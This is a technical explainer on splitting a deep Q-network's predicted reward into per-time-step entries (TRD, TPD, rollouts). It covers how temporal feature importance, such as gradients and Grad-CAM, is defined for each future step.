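# Measuring feature importance and action effects over time from the rewards a deep Q-network predicts

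## What a deep Q-network predicts and what its output leaves out

A deep Q-network is a neural network used to make a long series of decisions, such as the moves in a video game. It predicts how much reward will follow each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the design. The network learned to play seven Atari 2600 games from little more than the pixels and the score, and it beat all earlier methods on six of them and a human expert on three.

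A deep Q-network predicts a single number for each action, the sum of all the reward still to come. Some recent methods break that number up by time. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) proposes Temporal Reward Decomposition (TRD), which retrains a deep Q-network to output a separate predicted reward for each of the next time steps. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) proposes Temporal Policy Decomposition (TPD), which trains additional predictors alongside the unchanged agent. The information either method adds depends on what the original number contains.

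### The basic terms

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each time step, it receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. In the Atari games, the state comes from the screen images, the actions are joystick moves and button presses, and the reward is the change in the score. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single game.

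The reward on the next step is a poor guide to a good move because, as Mnih and colleagues point out, feedback on an action may arrive thousands of time steps later. The agent therefore has to weigh later rewards too, and it discounts them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1. A reward *n* steps away counts for γⁿ of its size. With γ = 0.99, the value Towers and colleagues used for Atari, a reward 40 steps away keeps about 67 per cent of its weight and one 100 steps away about 37 per cent.

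The Q-value of an action is the discounted total of future rewards that an agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. For a policy π, a state *s* and an action *a*:

$$Q_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_t+\gamma R_{t+1}+\gamma^2 R_{t+2}+\cdots\,\middle|\,S_t=s,\ A_t=a\right]$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward for the present step, $R_{t+1}$ is the reward one step later, and the sum continues over all future steps. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the expected value, an average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The condition on the right fixes only the present state and action, and the agent follows its policy from the next step on. So even for an action the agent would never choose, the Q-value is the expected value of this sum if the agent took that action once and then followed its policy.

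Towers and colleagues give the example of a drone that can fly up or down on a grid. If it goes down, it earns nothing on the first step and then picks up a coin worth 1 point on each of the next four. If it goes up, it earns nothing for four steps and then reaches a treasure chest worth 4 points. With γ = 0.95, the Q-value of going down is 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86 + 0.81 = 3.52, and the Q-value of going up is 4 × 0.8145 = 3.26. Both routes give 4 points in total, so the drone goes down only because of the discount factor.

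### How the network learns its numbers

Nobody supplies the agent with correct Q-values to copy. The algorithm behind the deep Q-network, Q-learning, dates from 1989 and gets round this with an identity known as the Bellman equation: under the best policy, the value of an action equals the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of the best action in the state that follows. After each step the algorithm can therefore compute a target,

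$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where *r* is the reward that has just arrived, *s′* is the new state, and the maximum picks out the highest Q-value that the network currently predicts there. Training adjusts the network to shrink the squared gap between *y* and its earlier prediction $Q(s,a)$. If the game has just ended, the target is the reward alone. The target thus includes the network's own prediction at a later state, a technique that goes by the name of bootstrapping.

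In the drone example, the first move down earns 0 and leads to a square where the four coins lie zero, one, two and three steps ahead. The best Q-value on that square is 3.71, so the update's target for the first move is 0 + 0.95 × 3.71 = 3.52. The update passes back only the total, 3.71, without the information that it comes from four coins on four successive steps. Every update loses the timing in this way. The network's inner layers may still hold some information about timing, but training does not require it.

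For a grid this small, a table with one entry per square and action would be enough. An Atari game has far too many possible screens for a table, so a neural network estimates the Q-values, including those for screens that never came up in training. Mnih and colleagues first turn each screen grey, shrink it and crop it to 84 by 84 pixels. They then stack the last four such frames into one input, because a single still image cannot show, for example, which way a ball is moving. The agent chooses an action only on every *k*-th frame and repeats it in between. One "time step" in these games is therefore several frames of play, and the same is true of the steps in charts of future rewards.

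The stacked frames go through convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters across an image to detect local patterns. The 2013 network had two convolutional layers. The better-known 2015 version, described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), has three, and its designers tested it on 49 games. A fully connected layer then combines the detected patterns, and a last layer has one output for each valid action. The first seven games had between 4 and 18 valid actions. A single pass through the network gives the Q-values of all the actions.

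Two further parts, the replay buffer and the target network, keep the training stable. The replay buffer stores past transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Training draws random batches from it because consecutive moments in a game are too similar to make good training data. Mnih and colleagues add that if the network currently favours moving left, new experience will come mostly from the left side of the screen, which can reinforce the bias. Their buffer held the most recent million frames. The target network is a frozen copy of the main network and is used to compute the target *y*. Without it, every adjustment to the main network would also shift the target. The training procedure refreshes the copy at intervals, and Towers and colleagues set the update frequency to 1,000.

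During training, the agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but with a small probability, ε, it picks one at random so that it keeps learning what other actions lead to. The maximum in the target does not account for these random moves, so the network estimates the return from playing greedily, which can differ a little from the return the agent actually gets.

### Reward clipping

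Scores differ greatly in scale between Atari games, and Mnih and colleagues wanted to use the same learning rate for every game. During training they therefore set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, and left zero rewards unchanged. They acknowledged that this prevents the agent from distinguishing large rewards from small ones.

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of *Ms. Pac-Man*, where eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points but clipping reduces that reward to 1. An agent trained on clipped rewards maximises how often it scores rather than how many points it earns, and the paper reports that this sometimes produces a qualitatively different way of playing. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) says that clipping makes learning easier and works well when the number of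 scoring events is a good proxy for the real objective, but results in a worse policy than necessary when it is a poor proxy. The same paper treats the discount factor as another handcrafted change to the objective, since the final evaluation may weigh later rewards differently.

Clipping limits what the predictions can explain about an agent. In a game with clipped rewards, a Q-value of 3 is a discounted count of scoring events minus any penalties, not a number of points. A pellet and a ghost count the same, and splitting the Q-value by time cannot recover the difference in their points because clipping removed it from the rewards used to train the network.

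### What one number per action leaves out

One of the drone's two routes gives a small reward on almost every step, and the other gives all its reward at the end. Someone who sees only their Q-values, 3.52 and 3.26, might think the routes are nearly equivalent. The Q-value is the sum of the rewards, but as Towers and colleagues note, nobody can recover the rewards from it because infinitely many sequences have the same sum.

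A Q-value is even more ambiguous when rewards are uncertain. With γ = 0.99, a Q-value of 0.5 could mean a certain reward of 1 about 69 steps away or a 50% chance of a reward of 1 on the present step. A person deciding whether to trust the agent would want to know which. Ruggeri and colleagues consider the problem worst for delayed rewards, where a chain of actions leads to a single reward and the Q-value doesn't show when that reward should come.

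A Q-value also omits the states the agent expects to pass through. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) call the Q-value an information bottleneck and illustrate this with a small decision problem. From the starting state, one action leads to an upper state and the other to a lower state, and each of these offers a choice between a reward of 2 and a reward of 1. Without discounting, the best total is 2 either way, so the starting state's value of 2 doesn't show which state the agent is heading for. They argue that, therefore, no method applied after training can in general recover the expected future states from Q-values. Their example depends on an exact tie, and both rewards arrive at the same time, so it concerns where the agent is going and has little bearing on when it will be rewarded, which the drone example covers.

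Running a simulator forward from the present state many times easily shows which rewards tend to follow, but not which rewards the agent's network predicted when it chose its action. The two can differ. Yau and colleagues show this in blackjack with a poorly performing agent that they trained on a small, fixed set of stored games. Its predictions put too much weight on going bust after taking another card, so it stops drawing early. Simulated hands would give the true odds but wouldn't explain the agent's choice. Ruggeri and colleagues raise more practical objections to a 2018 method that simulates only the most likely future. It ignores all other possible outcomes, and it needs a complete model of the environment, which is often not available.

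### Feature attribution and contrastive questions

Explanations of a prediction usually start from the input. Feature attribution scores each part of a network's input by its influence on a chosen output. When the input is an image, the scores form another image, called a saliency map. Three kinds of method are relevant here. Gradient methods calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each input value. They are fast and have a clear mathematical meaning, but Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) warn in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that these changes may not correspond to any screen the game could show. Perturbation methods alter a region, for instance by blurring it, and measure how much the output changes. It is hard to remove information this way without adding some, since a grey square pasted over a ball is itself a new object with edges. Shapley values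 come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff fairly among the players. Here the features are the players, and each feature's score is its average contribution across all the combinations of other features it could join.

An ordinary deep Q-network outputs Q-values, so importance scores computed from it describe a feature's influence on the total predicted reward and mix the near future with the far. Greydanus and colleagues had a similar problem with another type of agent that also predicts a single total. In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the far left of the wall became salient for that prediction just as the agent began to dig a tunnel there, and it stayed salient for about 70 frames. The region clearly mattered, but a map of the total can't show whether it mattered for the next brick or for the long run of points that comes once the ball is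 behind the wall.

People who ask for an explanation often want to know why the agent took one action rather than another. Researchers call this a contrastive question, with the chosen action as the "fact" and the alternative as the "foil". A deep Q-network outputs a Q-value for both, but comparing the two values gives the person who asked a correct and almost useless answer, such as that the drone went down because 3.52 is more than 3.26.

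There are better answers, and they come in more than one kind. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers more than 250 papers, describes methods that look for a slightly different state in which the agent would have picked the foil. Other methods compare what the two actions lead to. Of the ten works in the survey that explain an action by the reward it should bring, eight split the reward by type. For the drone this would mean one Q-value for coins and another for treasure, which is more informative than the bare total but still has no dates on it. TRD is one of the other two. (The survey stopped collecting papers in 2024, too early for TPD.)

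Splitting a Q-value by time is meant to help with three questions:

- **What reward does the network predict, and when?** For the drone, the answer separates four coins in a row from one chest at the end.
- **Which features of the input drive the prediction for a particular step?** In *Breakout* the position of the ball could matter most for a reward that is about to arrive, and the layout of the bricks for a later one.
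- **What would a different action change?** Two actions with nearly equal Q-values may lead to the same reward a step apart, or to futures that have little in common.

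## Splitting a Q-value into one expected reward per time step

The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, so we can split a Q-value into a list of expected rewards, one for each future time step. TRD trains the agent's own network to output this list, while TPD trains separate predictors for it. If a simulator exists, it can also provide the list.

### The reward vector

For a state *s* and an action *a*, Towers and colleagues define a reward vector with entries $q_0$ to $q_N$:

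$$q_i(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\gamma^i R_{t+i}\,\middle|\,S_t=s,\ A_t=a\right]\quad\text{for } i=0,\dots,N-1$$

$$q_N(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{i=N}^{\infty}\gamma^i R_{t+i}\,\middle|\,S_t=s,\ A_t=a\right]$$

The horizon, *N*, is the number of time steps that have their own entry. The last entry, $q_N$, is the tail element, which is the total reward expected from step *N* onwards. For a game with 18 actions, a deep Q-network has 18 outputs, while a TRD network with *N* = 40 has 18 × 41 = 738.

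The proof that the entries add up to the Q-value takes the rewards off the front of the sum one at a time. With every expectation conditional on the same state and action, the first step is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i R_{t+i}\right]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_t\right]+\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^i R_{t+i}\right]$$

This uses linearity of expectation, 𝔼[X + Y] = 𝔼[X] + 𝔼[Y]. The rule holds even if X and Y depend on each other, which matters because an early reward in a game often affects later ones. Repeating the step until *N* rewards are separated gives *N* expectations and one for the remainder, which are the *N* + 1 entries of the reward vector. Towers and colleagues also assume bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, which keep the infinite sum finite.

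The result is about the true expected rewards, which a trained network only estimates. Its individual estimates can be wrong even when their total is nearly right. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, a network that predicts a reward of 1 at step 3 when the reward will arrive at step 5 gets the Q-value wrong by only about 0.02. A TRD agent chooses its action by comparing the sums of each action's entries, so its vectors always sum to the Q-values it acts on, even when the predicted timing is wrong.

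In his doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, Towers (2025) changes the network because the "skills" he had tried to extract from an agent's behaviour after training were much less coherent than the ones he labelled by hand. He concluded that it is hard to recover information a network was never trained to output, and hard to confirm that the result accurately reflects how the network makes decisions.

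### The drone's two vectors

In the drone example, with its discount factor of 0.95, going down leads to the four coins and going up to the chest on the fifth step. With *N* = 4, the reward vectors are

- down: [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81], which sums to 3.52
- up: [0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26], which sums to 3.26

The fifth step falls into the tail element here. Nothing follows it in this small world, so the tail contains a single reward, but from the vector for going up alone, a reader could tell only that the 3.26 comes on the fifth step or later. With *N* = 5, the chest would get its own entry, followed by a tail of 0.

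Each entry includes its discount. Dividing entry *i* by γ<sup>i</sup> removes the discount, so each of the four coins is then worth 1 and the chest 4. This doesn't generally work for the tail element, because it combines rewards from steps with different discounts.

A long horizon needs many outputs, so Towers and colleagues also allow each entry to cover several steps. The group width, *w*, is the number of steps summed in one entry. The vector then reaches *N* × *w* steps ahead, and 30 steps can take 30 entries of one step or 6 entries of five. With *w* = 2 and *N* = 2 the drone's vectors become

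- down: [0 + 0.95, 0.90 + 0.86, 0.81] = [0.95, 1.76, 0.81]
- up: [0, 0, 3.26]

Grouping the steps in pairs leaves the totals unchanged but loses the order within each pair. The 0.95 could be a guaranteed reward of 0.95 on the first step or a coin on the second.

### How the network learns a vector

TRD learns by bootstrapping, as Q-learning does, but its target is a whole vector. The network looks up the reward vector of the best action in the next state and adjusts it to the present state's point of view. Suppose the agent took action *a* in state *s*, received reward *r* and arrived in *s′*. The target comes from five operations:

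1. For each action available in *s′*, add up the entries of its vector, and choose the action *a′* with the highest total.
2. Multiply the whole vector of *a′* by γ, because every reward in it is one step further away when seen from *s*.
3. Move each entry one place to the right, because a reward that is *i* − 1 steps from *s′* is *i* steps from *s*.
4. Merge the last two entries into the tail element. The reward that was the last one inside the horizon for *s′* now lies just beyond it.
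5. Put the observed reward *r* in the empty first place.

In symbols,

$$y_0=r,\qquad y_i=\gamma\,q_{i-1}(s',a')\ \text{ for } 1\le i\le N-1,\qquad y_N=\gamma\left[q_{N-1}(s',a')+q_N(s',a')\right]$$

If the episode ended at this step, the target is *r* followed by zeros. The loss is the mean of the squared differences between the entries of *y* and the entries of the network's present prediction for *s* and *a*. (The loss as printed by Towers and colleagues numbers one entry too many, and its first target adds up one reward too many, without discounts. The version here follows their definition of the vector and agrees with their pseudocode for *w* = 1.)

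This example uses *N* = 2 for the drone's first move down, so that the merging step has an effect. The best action on the next square immediately collects the first coin.

| | This step | Next step | Tail element | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector of the best action on the next square | 1 | 0.95 | 1.76 | 3.71 |
| The same, multiplied by 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.67 | 3.52 |
| Target, after the shift, the merger and the observed reward of 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 2.57 | 3.52 |

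The target sums to 3.52, which is exactly what ordinary Q-learning would have used. This is true in general. Towers and colleagues don't spell it out, but it follows from adding up the entries of *y*:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N}y_i=r+\gamma\sum_{i=0}^{N}q_i(s',a')=r+\gamma\max_{a}\sum_{i=0}^{N}q_i(s',a)$$

The right-hand side is the Q-learning target with the summed vector in place of the Q-value. The identity depends on the first operation, which picks the action with the highest total and takes that action's whole vector. At the drone's starting square, taking the maximum separately for each entry would combine the coins and the chest into [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 3.26], with a total of 5.97, which is more than any route can earn.

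If the values were stored in a table instead of a network, the sums of the entries would change exactly as Q-values do in Q-learning, so the known convergence result for Q-learning would apply to them. Once the best action in every state had stopped changing, the first entries would converge to the expected immediate rewards, then the second entries would converge, and so on down the vector. This argument goes beyond what Towers and colleagues prove, and it fails where two actions tie. Without discounting, both of the drone's routes are worth 4, so the vector for the square before the fork would show either four coins or one chest, depending on which route the table happened to rank higher. Near-ties can cause a similar problem in a trained network, because a small change in the weights can switch the preferred action in a later state. The predicted rewards in the vectors of earlier states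 then move to different time steps, while their totals hardly change.

Training a neural network to predict each entry also differs somewhat from training it to predict the total, because the error in the Q-value is the sum of the errors in the entries. Errors of opposite sign cancel, but errors of the same sign add up. With *N* = 40, an error of 0.01 in each of the 41 entries could produce an error of 0.41 in the total.

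### Why a loss on the total is not enough

A simpler method would keep the ordinary Q-learning loss, give the network *N* + 1 outputs per action and train only their sum. Towers and colleagues tried this and report that the outputs did not converge to the reward vector. They don't explain why, but the loss depends only on the sum of the outputs, so [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81] and [3.52, 0, 0, 0, 0] have the same loss, and nothing in the training favours the correct one.

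Each output is a weighted combination of the features in the last hidden layer. If the loss depends only on the sum of the outputs, the gradient is the same for every output's weights. Without a penalty on large weights, each update then changes all the outputs' weights by the same amount. The differences between those weights stay as the random initialisation set them, so the network's split of the Q-value across time steps is arbitrary.

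In the element-wise loss, information about timing comes from the first entry, whose target is the observed reward, without bootstrapping. The second entry learns from the first entry at the next state, and the third from the second, so each reward moves along the vector one place at a time. Errors spread the same way, so later entries depend on a longer chain of estimates.

### The cost of grouping steps

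With *w* above 1, the first entry needs a sum of *w* actual rewards, and the bootstrapped part of the target comes from the state *w* steps later. Towers and colleagues get both from a replay buffer that stores sequences of *w* steps. The target becomes

$$y_0=\sum_{i=0}^{w-1}\gamma^i R_{t+i},\qquad y_i=\gamma^w q_{i-1}(s_{t+w},a')$$

with the last two entries merged as before. This has a cost that they do not discuss. The reward vector is a prediction for the current policy, but in the stored sequence only the first action is free to be anything. The *w* − 1 actions after it ought to come from the current policy, and they actually came from whichever policy filled the buffer, including its random moves.

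Suppose the drone once went down and then, at random, turned back before it reached the first coin. With *w* = 1, turning back doesn't distort the target for the first move, because that target uses the prediction for the best action on the next square, which still includes the coin. With *w* = 2, the same data sets the target for the first entry to 0, even though the current policy would have earned 0.95.

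De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, found the same difficulty in a related family of algorithms. Skipping steps saves a great deal of computation when the policy is fixed, but when the agent is improving its policy, the savings may not be possible without approximations, because the learner needs the greedy action at the skipped steps. The size of the bias depends on the data. If the stored actions came from the current policy with a 1 per cent chance of a random move at each step, the value Towers and colleagues used, about 4 per cent of sequences with *w* = 5 would contain a random move among the intermediate actions, and about 21 per cent with *w* = 25. Data from older policies in the buffer adds to this by an amount that is hard to guess.

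### Temporal Policy Decomposition

Ruggeri and colleagues train TPD's predictors to estimate what happens *h* steps after a given action if the agent follows its existing policy π from the next step on. They call this the expected future outcome:

$$O_h(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[o_h\,\middle|\,S_0=s,\ A_0=a\right]$$

An outcome function assigns each transition a number between −1 and 1, and $o_h$ is the number for the transition at step *h*. The outcome can be the reward, suitably scaled, in which case $O_h$ is the expected undiscounted reward at step *h*. It can also be 1 if an event occurs in the transition and 0 otherwise, in which case $O_h$ is the probability of the event at step *h*.

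The predictors don't learn these numbers directly. They learn fixed-horizon values, which are discounted totals that stop at a given step, and the method gets the individual outcomes by subtraction:

$$F_h(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{i=0}^{h}\gamma^i o_i\right],\qquad O_h(s,a)=\frac{F_h(s,a)-F_{h-1}(s,a)}{\gamma^h},\qquad F_{-1}=0$$

For the drone's move down, the fixed-horizon values are 0, 0.95, 1.85, 2.71 and 3.52. Their successive differences are 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81, which match the entries in TRD. Dividing out the discount gives 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1.

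The learning rule comes from De Asis and colleagues, who developed it to make training stable rather than to explain decisions. They also noted that subtracting the values of neighbouring horizons gives the expected reward at one specific step. After a transition, the target for $F_h(s,a)$ is the observed outcome plus $\gamma F_{h-1}(s',a')$, where the policy π selects *a′*. Each value bootstraps from the value for a horizon one step shorter, down to a horizon of zero, whose value is known exactly. No value function bootstraps from itself, which removes a feedback loop that can make ordinary Q-learning diverge. In the game *LunarLander*, De Asis and colleagues trained a network with 64 horizons without a target network, and it improved more steadily than a deep Q-network trained the same way. TRD lacks this protection against divergence because its tail element still bootstraps from itself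 and affects the choice of *a′*.

Subtraction works only if the values for all the horizons are for the same policy. De Asis and colleagues also describe a version for agents that are still learning, in which each horizon has its own greedy policy. If the drone's chest were worth 5 points, the best total over the first four steps would be 2.71, from the coins, and the best total over five steps would be 4.07, from the chest. The difference, with the discount removed, is 1.67, but neither route gives a reward of 1.67 on the fifth step. TPD avoids this problem because it explains one fixed policy.

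Some predictions are much easier to interpret as event probabilities than as expected rewards. In the taxi game that Ruggeri and colleagues use for their tests, dropping off the passenger has a reward of 20 and running out of fuel has a reward of −100. If the agent has a 50 per cent chance of a drop-off and a 10 per cent chance of running out of fuel at the same step, the expected reward is 10 − 10 = 0. A reward vector would contain a 0 at that step, while the event probabilities would show how likely each outcome is. If a set of events covers every possible transition without overlap, and each event always brings the same reward, multiplying each event's probability by its reward and adding the results gives the expected reward for each step. TRD's recursion doesn't require the outcome to be a reward, so a network could learn vectors of event probabilities in the same way, but Towers and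 colleagues apply it only to rewards.

The two methods also describe slightly different things. TRD's entries are parts of the Q-value that the retrained agent uses to choose actions. TPD's predictors learn from observed outcomes and the agent's policy, and their targets don't use the agent's Q-values. If an agent greatly overestimates a reward and heads for it, a well-trained TPD predictor will show the reward that actually tends to follow. This helps forecast the agent's behaviour but doesn't reveal the overestimate that caused it. TRD can preserve such an error, but in the retrained network, which may differ from the original agent.

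### Learning from another policy's data

Contrastive questions need predictions for actions the agent would not normally take. A method therefore has to learn off-policy, which means learning about one policy from data produced by a different, more exploratory one. Ruggeri and colleagues write that expected future outcomes cannot be learned directly in this setting, and they give this as the reason for using fixed-horizon values as an intermediate step. They argue that learning to predict the outcome *h* steps ahead requires recorded sequences in which π chose every action after the first.

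That is correct for a predictor that fits the outcomes recorded *h* steps later. It is not correct for one that bootstraps. Expected outcomes obey a one-step recursion of their own,

$$O_h(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[O_{h-1}\big(s',\pi(s')\big)\right]\quad\text{for } h\ge 1$$

and learning from it requires only a stored transition from *s* and *a* to *s′*. The environment determines *s′*, whichever policy chose *a*. The learner works out π's action in *s′*, and nobody ever has to take it. TRD's target with *w* = 1 is this same recursion with a factor of γ for the discount, with the greedy policy as π. So TRD is itself a counterexample to the claim, although it was published first and Ruggeri and colleagues don't discuss it.

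The connection is closer still, as one can see by subtracting the update for one fixed horizon from the update for the next. The observed outcome appears in both targets and cancels:

$$\left(o+\gamma F_h\right)-\left(o+\gamma F_{h-1}\right)=\gamma\left(F_h-F_{h-1}\right)$$

The values in brackets are evaluated at *s′* and *a′*. The remaining expression is the TRD update for a single entry. If both procedures used tables with the same starting values, learning rates and policies, they would produce identical numbers at every step. None of the papers makes this comparison.

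The choice between TPD and TRD matters for neural networks because each estimate has its own error. TPD subtracts two totals that may both be large, and their errors need not cancel. It then divides the difference by γ<sup>h</sup>, which at step 40 multiplies the error by about 1.5 if γ = 0.99 and by nearly 8 if γ = 0.95. Training the predictors with γ = 1 avoids this increase, and is possible because fixed-horizon values add up a limited number of rewards and so stay finite without a discount. TRD's entries require no subtraction, but removing their discount for display enlarges their errors in the same way.

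Ruggeri and colleagues prove that their version converges when the values are stored in a table, provided that every combination of state and action keeps appearing in the data and the learning rates shrink suitably. Even with off-policy learning, if the data rarely contain the alternative action, its predicted outcomes are extrapolated from similar states under either method.

### Simulated rollouts

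The third route uses simulated runs, called rollouts, and needs no learned value predictions. Each rollout starts in the present state, takes the action being studied, then follows the policy and records the reward at each step. The average reward at each step over many rollouts estimates the same expected outcome as TPD.

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, use a model of how actions change the state, either known in advance or learned separately. Their procedure follows the most probable transition at each step and so produces a single sequence of states and actions. They then translate it into terms that a user would understand, such as being next to a forest or falling into a trap. For a contrastive question they build an alternative policy. If the user asks why the agent didn't first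 go right as far as the wall, the method adds a bonus to the Q-values of the actions in the question, and the bonus fades with distance from the present state. The comparison is then between two ways of behaving over a stretch of time, where TRD and TPD change one action and return to the agent's usual policy.

The single most probable sequence can be a poor guide to what will happen. In the taxi game, each move has a 10 per cent chance of getting stuck in traffic. The most probable sequence contains no traffic, but the chance of ten moves without traffic is only about 35 per cent. Averaging over many rollouts solves this but takes more computation. For an event with a probability of one half, estimating that probability with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 100 rollouts.

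*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models answer an operator's questions about an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. The system uses simulation to split the Q-value by time and by component of the reward, and one of the language models rewrites the reward function's code so that it returns the components separately. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation model isn't always available in practice. They chose simulation because it works on a finished agent without retraining it, whereas they say TRD and TPD require retraining. This is a little unfair to TPD, which trains only its predictors and leaves the agent unchanged.

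Rollouts also record which events happen together, and the learned methods do not. Suppose the predicted reward is 0.5 at step 23 and 0.5 at step 24. The agent may be certain of one reward and unsure of its timing, or it may face two separate chances that could bring two rewards or none. The averages are the same in both cases, but the individual rollouts would differ. Like the simulated blackjack hands, though, rollouts can't explain a choice that came from a mistaken prediction.

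### Splits by reward type and by future state

A Q-value can also be divided by reward component. Ruggeri and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Juozapaitis and colleagues that learns a separate Q-value for each component when the reward is a sum of components. The drone would have Q-values of 3.52 for coins and 0 for treasure if it went down, and 0 for coins and 3.26 for treasure if it went up. It is easy to divide by component and time together, because linearity of expectation allows one entry for every pair of component and time step.

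Other methods divide the future by state, which is more common in the field. In Saulières's survey, 16 of the works on expected outcomes describe future states and 10 describe rewards. Yau and colleagues learn a "belief map" alongside the Q-values, containing the expected discounted number of visits to every combination of state and action. Its update has the same form as Q-learning's, with a count of 1 for the current state and action in place of the reward. Multiplying each count by the reward for that combination and adding the products gives the Q-value. Yau and colleagues prove that this holds exactly throughout training if the belief map and the Q-values both start at zero, but note that the proof does not apply to neural networks, which start from random weights.

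A belief map shows where the agent expects to go, but discounting makes the timing ambiguous. With γ = 0.95, an entry of 0.90 could mean a guaranteed visit in two steps or a 90 per cent chance of being there immediately. The map also needs an entry for every combination of state and action, which is infeasible for Atari screens unless one first groups the screens into a manageable number of categories.

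In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Based on Q-Value Decomposition by Expected State Transitions*, Tsuchiya, Mori and Egi reduce the number by letting the user define groups of possible next transitions. Each group has its own critic, an extra network that estimates the Q-value assuming the next transition belongs to that group. The critics' targets use the original agent's Q-values, which ties the explanation to the agent's own estimates. The average of the critics' outputs, weighted by the probability of each group, should equal the original Q-value. These outputs suit questions such as how bad the agent considers a power cut to be, but they don't show the expected reward at each time step.

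### How much lies beyond the horizon

A reward vector shows when rewards are expected only within the horizon. If the agent expects the same reward *c* on every step for ever, the Q-value is *c*/(1 − γ) and the tail element is γ<sup>N</sup>*c*/(1 − γ), so the tail's share of the Q-value is γ<sup>N</sup>. Towers and colleagues used γ = 0.99 for their Atari agents and *N* = 40, *w* = 1 for the explanations. With constant rewards, these settings put about 67 per cent of the Q-value (0.99<sup>40</sup>) in the tail element and the remaining third in the other 40 entries. They don't report this calculation.

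TPD has no tail element, so it leaves out the later outcomes. For outcomes between −1 and 1, Ruggeri and colleagues give a bound of γ<sup>N</sup>/(1 − γ) on the size of the missing part of the value. With the same discount and horizon, the bound is about 67, while the largest possible value is 100. A constant reward of 1 reaches the bound exactly, so it can't be improved without knowing something about the rewards.

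In real games, the tail's share of the Q-value depends on when rewards arrive. If the reward is constant but the game ends after 100 more steps, the share falls to 48 per cent. It can range from zero, if the only reward arrives soon, to the whole Q-value, if nothing arrives within 40 steps. For an endless stream of equal rewards, a discount factor of 0.95 would reduce the share to 13 per cent, but at 0.99 getting it below 10 per cent takes a window of 230 steps. Forty entries could cover that window with *w* = 6, but the timing would be coarser and the targets would depend on more of the old policy's actions.

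The agent chooses between actions by comparing totals that include the undated tail elements, so the tails count fully. If two actions have the same 40 dated entries but different tails, the agent's preference comes entirely from rewards beyond the horizon.

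## Defining feature importance and action effects at each future step

Each entry of a reward vector is an output of the network, so any method that scores how the input influences a Q-value can also score how it influences a single predicted reward. The result is temporal feature importance, the influence of one input feature on the reward predicted for one future step. With some attribution methods, but not all, a feature's scores for the individual steps add up to its score for the Q-value.

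Let $A_f(y)$ be the score that a method gives to feature *f* for an output *y*. The method is additive over time if, for a fixed state and action,

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N}A_f(q_i)=A_f(Q)$$

where the sum includes the tail element. An additive method lets a reader divide a feature's influence on the Q-value between near and distant rewards. Without additivity, the maps for separate steps may still be informative, but they are no longer parts of the map for the Q-value. Towers and colleagues don't examine this property, but whether it holds follows from each method's formula.

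### Gradients and Grad-CAM

The simplest score is the derivative of the predicted reward with respect to a pixel's value, $A_f(q_i)=\partial q_i/\partial x_f$. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so plain gradients are additive over time.

Many saliency maps show only the size of the gradient, so the maps for individual steps may not add up to the map for the Q-value. If making a pixel brighter delays a predicted reward, its gradient might be −0.5 for step 3 and 0.5 for step 5. These gradients cancel in the Q-value, but their sizes add up to 1.

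Towers and colleagues use Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017 for image classifiers. It scores places on the screen through one of the network's convolutional layers. The layer's output consists of channels, and each channel is a grid showing how strongly one learned filter responds at each place. Let $F^k_{uv}$ be the response of channel *k* at place (*u*, *v*), and let *Z* be the number of places. For one entry of the reward vector, Grad-CAM first gives every channel a weight, the average gradient of the entry over that channel:

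$$\alpha_k^{(i)}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial F^k_{uv}}$$

It then adds up the weighted channels at each place and sets negative results to zero:

$$L^{(i)}_{uv}=\max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^{(i)}F^k_{uv}\right)$$

The maps for the separate steps add up to the Q-value's map before the cut-off at zero, because the weights are averages of gradients, but usually not after it. Suppose the weighted sum at one place is 0.5 for step 3, −0.3 for step 8 and zero for every other step. After the cut-off, the Q-value's map is 0.2 there, while the maps for steps 3 and 8 are 0.5 and 0. The separate maps can add up to more than the Q-value's map, as they do here, but never to less. The cut-off also hides whatever lowers a predicted reward, such as an obstacle in the agent's path, and someone trying to understand the prediction may well want to see that.

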